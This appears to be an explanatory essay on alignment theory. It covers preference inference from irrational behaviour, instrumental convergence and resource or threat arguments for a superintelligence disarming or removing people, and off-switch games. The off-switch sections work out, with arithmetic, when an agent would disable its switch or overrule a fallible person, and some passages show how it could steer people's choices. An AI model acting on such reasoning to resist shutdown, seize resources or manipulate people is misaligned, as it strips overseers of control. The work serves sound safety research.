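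Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They simulated people moving around small grids with rewards on some of the squares. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, with noisy versions of each. A neural network had to learn both how each simulated person planned and what the rewards were. To avoid the impossibility result, they either gave the network some tasks with known rewards or started it as a nearly rational planner and let it adjust from there.

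They scored each method by letting an optimal planner act on the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the true reward it earned. Averaged over all the demonstrators, assuming perfect rationality earned 67.0% of the maximum, assuming noisy rationality earned 79.7%, and the two learning methods earned 89.5% and 86.4%. The results for the naive planner, which gives in to temptation much as the smoker does, also show how far prediction and understanding can separate:

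| Method | Share of true reward earned | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is rational | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Assume the demonstrator is noisily rational | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near rationality | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 71.1% |

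The method in the last row was the best at predicting what the demonstrator would do on new grids, but it was almost useless for working out what the demonstrator wanted. This is a practical example of the impossibility result. Nothing tied the planner to rationality, so the network found a combination of planner and rewards that matched the behaviour, even though those rewards had little to do with the demonstrator's own.

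The experiment is less encouraging about learning biases in general. A neural network plans imprecisely, and an exact planner that assumed rationality earned 96.1% with the same naive demonstrator, more than any of the learning methods, though it fell to 8.7% when a rational demonstrator's choices became noisy. Shah and colleagues conclude that systems will need both learning and built-in knowledge of human biases, at least until better learned planners arrive. They tested simulated agents with known goals, but nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one.

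Errors can sometimes reveal what people want. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who can go for either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole on the way. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward he prefers, so his choice doesn't show his preference. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the reward he likes more. An observer who knows about the optimism therefore learns more about what the optimist wants than about what the rational person wants, but one who doesn't know may conclude that the optimist doesn't mind falling into holes.

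### How well AI systems predict human choices

The most ambitious attempt so far to predict human choice is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues built from the language model Llama 3.1 70B (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and trained the model further on the participants' responses. This training added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original model's and took about five days on a single processor.

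Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They measured fit by the probability a model gave to the choice each person actually made, which is a finer test than counting correct guesses. Their averages translate into a typical probability of about 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama without the extra training, and 57% for the specialised models psychologists had written for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The margin was much wider on a three-option gambling task missing from the training data, where Centaur gave the actual choice a typical probability of 66% and the specialised model gave it 38%.

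These are good results for a general model, but they fall well short of the perfect knowledge that Armstrong and Mindermann assume their observer has. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap is noise that no model could predict. The experiments are also skewed towards participants from rich Western countries and towards learning and decision tasks that can be presented as text. Choosing between two slot machines in a laboratory, for example, is quite different from deciding whether to switch off an AI system.

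Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute what follows from that. Orr, Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that two systems can perform the same function in different ways, so matching human outputs doesn't show that Centaur works as people do. Binz and colleagues claim less than some of this criticism suggests, since they describe a model that predicts behaviour as a step towards a unified theory that has yet to be developed.

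They also give an example of prediction leading to explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted choices less accurately than Centaur, so the researchers examined the choices that only Centaur had predicted correctly. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that combined counting ratings with following the more reliable expert fitted the data as well as Centaur did and was still readable by a person. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes readable psychological models as computer code, and reports that these matched or exceeded Centaur.

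So an optimiser may be able to both predict people and describe how they decide. But even with the readable rule, no one can judge whether siding with the reliable expert was wise or foolish without adding that the participants wanted the better product.

Language models without this special training err in a different way, by overestimating how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several models from 2024 predicted people's choices between gambles, using human data on 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that maximises expected winnings, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to human behaviour when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's.

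The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports a similar result for somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come closest to a set fraction of the average. Players would all pick 0 if they were perfectly rational and expected everyone else to be, but real people don't.

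Work from 2026 mostly looks at the models' own choices rather than how well they predict ours. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning models tend to maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models a choice between standard and premium versions of everyday products. When the wording suggested a treat rather than a routine purchase, every model chose the premium version more often, as people do. According to the theory the study tested, people do this because a treat makes quality matter more to them and price matter less. Only 26% of the combinations of model and wording showed both changes. No people answered the same questions, so the comparison is with a theory of human choice, but it suggests that a system can reproduce a human bias for different reasons. Such a system could wrongly forecast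 how shoppers would respond to a price rise, even if it had matched their choices well before.

### What each kind of agent would need to know

An indifferent agent has a practical reason to understand how people make choices. No real agent knows how everyone would act in every case, and a superintelligence would put people in situations they had never faced. A model of how people decide is more likely to predict their behaviour in those situations than a record of their past choices. But the agent has no reason to find out which choices are mistakes. Two accounts of the smoker that predict the same behaviour in every situation lead it to the same plans. It might still use "biases" as a convenient shorthand, and it could use the framing effect to win a vote without deciding which wording brought out the voters' real wishes.

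For a caring agent the same difference can matter a great deal. Suppose it is deciding whether to hide the man's cigarettes. Hiding them is worth 10 if his smoking is an error and 0 if he truly values it, and leaving them is worth 0 and 10. If the agent thinks the two cases equally likely, it expects 5 whatever it does. If it knew which was true, it would get 10, so the knowledge is worth 5. More observation of the man won't supply it unless the agent has some assumption that links what he does to what he wants. (Whether it should obey him in the meantime is a separate problem.)

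It could take that assumption from people. Human judgements about who is making a mistake are a kind of behaviour, and a system can learn to predict them. Liu and colleagues showed models 47 choices that someone had made between groups of sweets, and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. A superintelligence would presumably do better. An indifferent one could learn these judgements as easily as a caring one, but only the caring one would have a reason to act on them.

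A caring agent would also have to decide how far to trust those rankings. People made them as if the person choosing were almost perfectly rational, although people's own choices often aren't. An agent that adopted this standard without correction might decide too readily that the smoker wants to smoke. To correct the standard, it would need some idea of what people would say if they judged better.

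An agent that values knowledge might or might not try to explain human errors. If it wants short theories that predict accurately, a theory that a person wants nothing is as good as any. It would care about the difference between a person's errors and wishes only if its goal included learning that difference.

Human fragility is a partial parallel, because death rates can be predicted without being explained. In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that the risk of dying rises roughly exponentially through adult life, and insurers have priced policies on that pattern ever since. In modern populations the risk doubles about every eight years. Biologists still disagree about why, including how much of ageing comes from accumulated damage and how much from genes that help the young and harm the old. An agent that only needed to know how long its human workers would live could use insurers'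 mortality tables, and one that wanted to kill people would need to know even less, such as that they die without air. Slowing ageing requires knowledge of its mechanism, which centuries of accurate mortality tables haven't provided.

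## Does instrumental convergence make people obstacles?

Agents with very different final goals might all try to keep operating and gather resources, but that alone does not bring them into conflict with people. Anyone who argues that they would remove people has to explain how people would get in their way, which could happen in two quite different ways.

People can interfere with an agent by switching it off, changing its goal, or building a rival that wants the same resources for something else. They also take up matter and energy that the agent could use, since they live on sunlit land, burn fuel, and have bodies made of useful elements. Bostrom mentions the two problems together, but only the threat of interference depends on how much power people have. That threat shrinks as the agent becomes much stronger than people, and disarming them would remove it as effectively as killing them.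 The conflict over resources remains even if people are completely harmless.

### The resource argument as a model

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the resource argument into mathematics. The universe in its model consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each, and more resources make more actions possible. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score.

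The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives the region the same score whatever happens there. If people live in such a region, the agent has only one reason to act there, which is to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action "null" if it produces no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that may need some resources to get going, but returns at least as much as it takes at every step and at some step returns more. They compare it to building solar panels, which takes a lot of energy and later pays it back. (The comparison is loose, because their definition doesn't allow even a temporary loss.)

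The lemma starts from a plan in which the agent takes only null actions in the people's region. If that region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the plan leaves idle, the agent can add it without lowering its score. The agent still has the resources to produce the same outcomes in the other regions, and its score doesn't depend on what happens in the people's region.

So far, the agent has no reason either to take resources from people or to avoid taking them. But if the extra resources would let it score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan includes an action that extracts resources from the people's region. A last theorem shows that this holds even for an agent that cares about that region, provided the gain elsewhere is greater than the biggest difference the region's state could make to the agent's score.

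Suppose each unit of resources adds 1 to the agent's score, and the region the agent cares about supplies 100 units. Taking the people's region uses 5 units and yields 20, so the agent ends up with 100 − 5 + 20 = 115. If it leaves people alone, it ends up with 100, so it will do that only if something makes up the 15-point difference.

| Change to the example | Sparing people | Taking their region |
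|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 115 |
| Taking the region uses 21 units | 100 | 99 |
| Trade with people brings a net gain of 16 | 116 | 115 |
| The agent itself values the region, as people keep it, at 16 | 116 | 115 |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue against the physicist Frank Tipler, who suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. If the other region supplied a million units instead of 100, the gap would still be 15, so the agent's choice depends only on whether the people's region yields more than the agent uses to take it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it would, since a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds an average of about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter.

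Their reply assumes that the last 15 units are worth having. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery. Other agents might gain something from each extra unit, but less and less as they accumulated more. With a million units, such an agent might value another 15 so little that even a faint preference for leaving people alone would outweigh them. A paperclip maximiser's gains don't shrink in this way, because each unit makes about as many paperclips as the one before.

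The theorem also doesn't show that an agent would remove people, because it could extract resources from a region without removing the people in it. Buying goods from people and putting solar panels in an empty desert are both non-null actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that a powerful enough agent would choose whichever action got the most out of the region, without much regard for whether people could still live there. That is plausible for an agent that can use every square metre, but it relies on a premise about technology that isn't part of the theorem.

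They also give a toy example in which an agent's concern for a region doesn't protect its inhabitants. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about, and it can destroy a digit to get the energy to change another. If it is indifferent to a region, it destroys all the digits there, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s to improve elsewhere. If it cares about the region, it still leaves at most one 0, because it either changes the 0s to 1s or destroys them. An inhabitant who liked a mixture of 0s and 1s would lose it in both cases. People would be safe only if the agent cared about their region in roughly the way they do.

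The model assumes that the agent knows what every plan will lead to. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and other agents appear only as a predictable part of the environment. The agent is not part of the world it acts on, so the model can represent someone switching it off only artificially. Taking a region therefore uses a known amount of resources and never fails. If the attempt had a one-in-five chance of leaving the agent with nothing, it would be worth only 0.8 × 115 = 92, and the agent would do better to leave people alone, at least until the odds improved.

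### The threat argument and the value of options

In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that bears more directly on whether an agent would let people switch it off. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* explains, their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The theorem applies to two choices that lead to separate sets of futures. If one set contains a copy of the other with the states relabelled, the choice with more futures is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions.

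Turner and colleagues use "most" to refer to the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to states. Suppose a patient agent can end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, on in a library, or on in a workshop. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Being switched off gets the 3 in two of them, so the agent prefers to stay on in the other four. If the agent could stay on in nine states instead of two, and all ten states had different rewards, being switched off would be best in one-tenth of the assignments.

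An agent that stays on can reach many outcomes, and being off is only one, so the agent's best outcome is more likely to require staying on. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### From useful to worth pursuing

Gallow disputes an inference in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence, that because certain things would help agents with many different goals, those agents are likely to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions the same part of the argument because it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

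A defender might reply that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that the downsides of getting them would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can say the downsides would be small without assuming something about the agent's desires.

Gallow treats an unknown agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires, with no outcome favoured in advance. In any one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options, so it is as likely to prefer leaving the people's region alone as taking it over. The agent may care how it gets its resources and what else happens, so it could prefer 115 units in a world without people to 115 units in a world with them, or the reverse.

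This result doesn't protect people from an agent that really is indifferent to them. The agent in the resource model takes their region because it has no preferences about the region to weigh against the 15 units. Gallow's argument shows that we can't conclude a superintelligence would be indifferent in this way just because we don't know its goals.

Gallow finds that an agent with random desires would still be somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many simple decisions it would also tend to keep its present desires, and it would favour choices that lead to further choices. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait and choose from four others, and is equally likely to want any of the five most. It will wait 80% of the time, because four of the five prizes require waiting.

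None of these patterns implies human extinction. Eliminating people might leave more to chance, because their response would be hard to predict. A world without people might also offer the agent fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it. And an agent can favour having further choices without protecting its own survival. Gallow describes a repeated game in which the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. An agent with random desires would be more likely to play at least one round than to take the safe option straight away.

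People could also threaten an agent by changing its goal. Gallow thinks goal preservation is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. If that is right, an agent could be fully rational and still let people change its goal, which would remove one motive for disarming them, though the danger that they might switch it off would remain.

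Gallow's results undermine the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, but they are not very reassuring. In a choice between two options, an agent with random desires would favour the disastrous one half the time. Tarsney, who defends part of the convergence claim, says that a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

### When power predicts an agent's choices

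Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes. If one position lets an agent with unknown goals do everything it could do from another, and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the range is wider in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position and would accept some risk to reach it. Tarsney argues that this partly vindicates several familiar convergent goals, such as survival. An agent usually gives up no options by surviving, because it can still bring about whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing.

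Tarsney then shows that this kind of comparison often fails. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 is easy to please, and expects a value of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 is harder to please, and expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on what the agent wants, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could predict the choices of agents whose goals are entirely unknown.

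Killing people has the same problem. An agent that killed everyone would lose access to every outcome in which they were alive, unless it could recreate them, so it would no longer have all the options it had before. Disarming people would keep those outcomes available and make others easier to achieve. An agent seeking power, as Tarsney defines it, therefore has a clearer reason to take control away from people than to kill them.

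An agent doesn't always have to take power from others to have it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has absolute power over the order without depriving the others of it. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way. People would probably be in that position if an optimiser wanted their land, although those who were easy to persuade might give way without noticing.

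The predictions become stronger as an agent gets closer to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every optimiser would rate absolute power at least as highly as any other position, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. An agent that could realistically obtain such power would be tempted unless it already expected to do very well or stood to lose a lot by trying. If many powerful agents kept one another in check, the convergence claim would be much less useful for predicting what any of them would do. Tarsney's results give the threat argument the most support when a superintelligence has no equals, which is the case the argument's defenders usually have in mind.

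### From some power to total power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity for good. He finds the third claim, which is much stronger than the others, unproven. Money, for example, is useful to almost everyone, and most people pursue some of it, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and about fairness. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

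*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, challenges the resource model. Thorstad finds it plausible but unsurprising that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, and compares this to the way he grinds coffee beans every morning. If an agent does care about people, how it treats them depends on how much weight it gives to the region where they live. Thorstad thinks designers could easily set that weight high, and the agent would then move resources towards people instead of away from them.

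The example with 0s and 1s suggests why this might not be enough. An agent that puts a high weight on the people's region fills it with 1s whether or not people wanted 1s, so the designers would have to get right both what the agent cares about and how much it cares.

Thorstad also suggests that designers could limit how much utility an agent can gain or make it averse to risk. Or they could have it estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's value by that probability. If the agent put this at 0.5 for taking the people's region and 1 for leaving it alone, taking the region would be worth 57.5 and leaving it alone 100. This works only if the estimate stays accurate when the agent would gain from a higher one, but people's judgements can be influenced. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that designers could avoid the conclusion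 by not building powerful maximisers or by giving them suitable goals, but they consider how to do so reliably an unsolved problem.

Thorstad challenges Turner's theorem by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do nothing except, say, count sheep. In the earlier example, if being switched off led to six kinds of sheep-counting and staying on still led to a library and a workshop, the best outcome would be in Dreamland in three-quarters of the assignments. The theorem would then predict that most agents choose to count sheep. Defenders can accept that prediction, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents safe. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad finds that reply reasonable, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to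 what an agent will do, and the theorem's conclusion about shutdown relies on counting states.

Thorstad also doubts that facts about reassigned rewards explain anything about a particular agent. A man who could help an old lady across the road could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values among those four acts would make him a criminal, but it isn't luck that he's not one, because his upbringing and his understanding of other people made him unlikely to have the shuffled values.

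Turner and Prasad Tadepalli offered a possible reply in 2022. They speculated that different reward settings in training would produce AI systems with different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. If so, designers really would be choosing among the shuffled possibilities, and most settings would produce a system that sought power. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond what they proved, and that designers don't choose settings at random.

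Defenders of the argument often rely on the possibility that designers will make mistakes. In one experiment, a system trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system, and that broad training should make such errors rarer. He asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange shows that the model could recognise the moral objection, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would act with real power.

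### Trade with people

Some writers have argued that powerful machines would treat people well because the machines would benefit from cooperating. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two computer scientists who hold versions of this view. Mark Waser regards trade and cooperation as convergent instrumental goals too, and J. Storrs Hall expects AI systems to behave ethically in order to gain from comparative advantage. Under this principle, associated with David Ricardo, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The weaker party specialises in whatever it is least bad at, which frees the stronger one for other work.

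Ricardo's argument compares trade with no trade and assumes that each side keeps what it owns, so it doesn't cover the option of taking the other side's land. Suppose that people use 8 of their region's 20 units to stay alive and turn the other 12 into goods for the agent. If the agent can do at least as much with the same resources, those goods are worth at most 12 units to it. Trade then raises its total from 100 to at most 112, while taking the region, which uses 5 units, raises it to 115. Under these assumptions, trade can be better for the agent only if taking the region uses more than the 8 units people need to stay alive. If people resisted well enough that taking the region used 9 units, the agent would end up with 111, less than the 112 it could get from trade.

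The argument from trade is therefore strongest while people can defend themselves. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly accept Waser's view only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

People might still be safe if they could do something that the agent couldn't do better itself. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that they almost never could. It points out that a human paired with a chess program now plays worse than the program alone, and that doctors using AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. An agent that wanted a variety of opinions could design many different artificial minds, which would be more diverse than people and use less energy.

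Chess and diagnosis are narrow tasks with clear right answers, so they provide little evidence about work that depends on knowing what people want. But such work would matter to an indifferent agent only while it needed something from people. The argument is also about whether people are useful, and being useless doesn't by itself make them obstacles. An agent that had no use for people would still need a reason to put effort into removing them, such as the resources they occupy or the threat they pose.

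### What fragility and irrationality add

Fragility makes people less of a threat, since beings who need air pose little danger to an agent that can operate in a vacuum. This weakens the agent's reason to remove them, but fragility also makes them easier to remove. Suppose people have a 10% chance of switching the agent off, which would lose it all 100 units, and removing them would use 5. If we ignore the value of their land, the agent expects 90 units if it leaves them alone and 95 if it removes them. If they were so frail that their chance of success was only 1% and removing them used 0.5 units, the agent would expect 99 and 99.5. It would still remove them, but it would gain only 0.5 units by doing so instead of 5. It would leave them alone only if their frailty reduced the danger by a larger proportion than it reduced the resources needed to remove them.

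Frail people may also have more reason to strike early, since a small mistake by the agent could kill them. Their frailty doesn't stop them from building machines much tougher than they are. The most serious danger people pose to a superintelligence might be that they could build a second one. It could guard against that by controlling the factories that make advanced computer chips, which would take power away from people without killing anyone.

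Human fragility is most dangerous in the resource argument, because an agent seeking resources could kill people without trying to. Waste heat from enough machinery would kill them, as would dust that blocked the sun or a change made to the air to protect metal from corrosion. Taking only some of people's resources might therefore be as deadly as taking all of them.

Fragility also means people need a lot of resources to stay alive. A person needs about 10 million joules of food a day, roughly the energy in the sunlight that falls on one square metre of land. But crops store only about 1% of that light, often less, so each person's food takes up at least a hundred square metres. A solar panel would turn about a fifth of the same light into electricity. In the trade example, people's own needs had to be smaller than the resources needed to take their region. Fragility increases those needs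 and makes the region easier to take.

Irrationality matters in the trade example because it can make people less reliable. Suppose a bargain with people would bring the agent 16 if they kept it, while taking their region would bring 15. If people kept such bargains only 90% of the time and the agent got nothing otherwise, the bargain would be worth 14.4, and the agent would take the region. But if the agent could use its knowledge of their errors to choose better wording or timing and raise the rate to 95%, the bargain would be worth 15.2, and the agent would trade. So an agent can sometimes steer people instead of removing them, though this wouldn't necessarily benefit them, since an agent that could steer them this well could also persuade them to accept worse terms.

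Someone who always underestimates how long a job will take is a poor partner, but the agent can plan for the delay. Unpredictable errors are harder to plan for, and they matter most where a single mistake could be disastrous. For example, people with nuclear weapons might fire them when doing so served nobody's interests, including their own. A cautious agent would have more reason to disarm such people than to disarm equally hostile people who never acted against their own interests. It would also have more reason to be careful about how it disarmed them, because it couldn't be sure what they would do when they noticed.

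## Does human error give an optimiser a reason to stop deferring to people?

People who make unpredictable mistakes are a hazard to an agent that wants their land, but they can also be a problem for an agent that wants what is good for them. If such an agent expects a person to choose badly, it has a reason not to let her choose.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this problem to a single decision. An agent has a plan and wants only what is best for one person, but it doesn't know whether the plan would help or harm her. She knows, although she can't write down her preferences in full. The agent can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0 to her. Or it can defer, by proposing the plan and waiting for her to allow it or switch the agent off.

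Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting is then worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. If she never makes mistakes, deferring is worth 10p, because she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. At p = 0.6, acting is worth 2, switching off is worth 0 and deferring is worth 6.

Deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other two moves, whatever the odds and the stakes. She gets either the plan or 0, whichever is better for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Good's theorem about free information, because the agent learns from her decision whether the plan is good. The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes surer of its plan. At p = 0.99, deferring is worth 9.9 and acting 9.8.

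The result holds only if her decision depends on what the plan is worth. If lightning might cut the power while the agent waited, waiting would give her either the plan or 0 at random, which on average is worth no more than the better of the two. An agent that saw her decisions as similarly random would have no reason to wait for them.

An agent that is indifferent to people also has little reason to defer to them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human intervention only hinders an agent that treats its goal as settled, if the intervention has no corrective value for that goal. A paperclip maximiser learns nothing about paperclips from people's dislike of its plan, so it would resist a wise person as firmly as a foolish one. The quality of human judgement affects the decision to defer mainly when the agent cares about people.

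### Adding mistakes

Now suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, which simplifies to 10(p − e). When p is at least one half, the best alternative is to act, and deferring is better only if e is below 1 − p. (When p is lower, the best alternative is switching off, and deferring is better only if e is below p.)

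| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate the agent tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

An agent that acts alone is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a person who decides for it is wrong with probability e. Either mistake loses 10 in this example, so the agent defers to the person only when e is less than 1 − p.

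The person is equally fallible in every row of the table; only the agent's confidence changes. Her fallibility hardly matters while the agent knows little, but it becomes an obstacle once the agent knows more, even though the agent's objective is always to do what is best for her.

Suppose p = 0.95, and the agent asks her and she tells it to stop. The plan is still 68% likely to be good, since 0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.68. The agent would want to go ahead whatever she said, so her answer wouldn't help it decide, and waiting for her decision would only give her a chance to stop a plan that is probably good.

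Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Few people would want the car to show the toddler a big red off switch. The same reasoning is more troubling applied to adults, because their judgement might be about as useful to a superintelligence as the toddler's is to the car.

Mistakes aren't always equally likely or equally harmful. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the agent's choice depends on the probability that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's reliability in each case.

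A larger potential loss can make a confident agent tolerate much more human error. If a bad plan would lose 100 instead of 10, an agent at p = 0.95 would tolerate an error rate of about 34% instead of 5%. The direction of the errors matters too. With the original stakes, acting without deferring is worth 9. Deferring to a timid person who stops a fifth of good plans and every bad one is worth 7.6, so the agent would bypass them. Deferring to a reckless person who allows every good plan and a fifth of the bad ones is worth 9.4, so the agent would consult them.

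Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the person is noisily rational, so her worst mistakes are the rarest. If the agent's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best move is:

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C

C is the probability that the person overrides the move the agent would have made alone. S is the average rate at which her chance of approving the plan rises with its value. The first term is what the agent gains because her decisions depend on the plan's value, and it is small when the agent is confident about that value or her judgement is erratic. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if she overrode it at random.

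A designer could encourage deference by making the agent less confident than the evidence warrants, but this would make the agent less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person did best when the agent's uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt did more harm when the agent had more actions to choose from.

### Reasons to bypass a rational person

People can reason perfectly and still decide wrongly because they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an agent and a person who may each know things the other doesn't. The agent sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. This can happen even if the person infers nothing from the agent's choice, so the result doesn't depend on the two interpreting each other's moves.

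To the agent, a decision made in ignorance is as bad as an irrational one. If the agent has seen test results that the person hasn't, and she would decide wrongly 20% of the time without them, it will act alone once p exceeds 0.8. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* points out that AI systems might have vast amounts of private information in many of the settings where shutdown matters most.

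Asking may also have a downside. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person who can send the agent information about her preferences, with a penalty for each message. With that penalty, an agent that is certain of her preferences never defers to her, even if she is rational. In the earlier example, if asking her carried a penalty of 1, the agent would stop deferring to a faultless person once p passed 0.9. Waiting for an answer is itself a penalty, and it might be a large one for a system that thinks much faster than people do.

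The original game ends after one decision, and *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines what happens when it continues. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent works out a person's goal while helping her pursue it. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. An agent that someone switches off can't learn or help in later rounds, so it has more to lose by deferring than in the one-decision game. A perfectly rational person who knew this would weigh that loss before using the switch, but a hasty one might not.

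*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. The agent might not value learning, or it might value learning but be unsure that it would learn people's actual preferences. The case for deferring depends on the agent treating a person's decision as valuable information, so it is weaker for any agent that doesn't.

### Random and predictable mistakes

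So far, the agent has known how often the person errs but not when. If the agent knows that the person always gives the wrong answer, it knows both. With p at 0.6, deferring to this person is worth 10 × (0.6 − 1) = −4, but the agent can treat "stop" as "go ahead" and vice versa, which is worth 6, as much as deferring to someone who never errs. If the person answered at random, the answers would contain no information. Deferring would then be worth 1, so the agent would do better to ignore the answers and act, which is worth 2.

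Many people are regularly wrong in the same direction. Suppose a man always books his taxi for 20 minutes too late to catch his train. An agent that knows this can send the taxi 20 minutes before the time he asked for. If he were equally likely to book it for 20 minutes too early, the agent couldn't tell from his booking alone which way to correct it.

Human error gives an agent that cares about a person a reason to study how that person makes mistakes, because the agent can still learn what they want from a mistaken order. Error also gives the agent a reason to overrule them, since it can use what it learns only by doing something other than what they ordered.

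*Human irrationality* includes a driving simulation in which an observer tries to work out which of four sets of preferences a driver has. The drivers who planned furthest ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the observer learned almost nothing from them. Short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged if they didn't. When the observer knew how short-sighted they were, watching them reduced its uncertainty from four equally likely possibilities to the equivalent of two.

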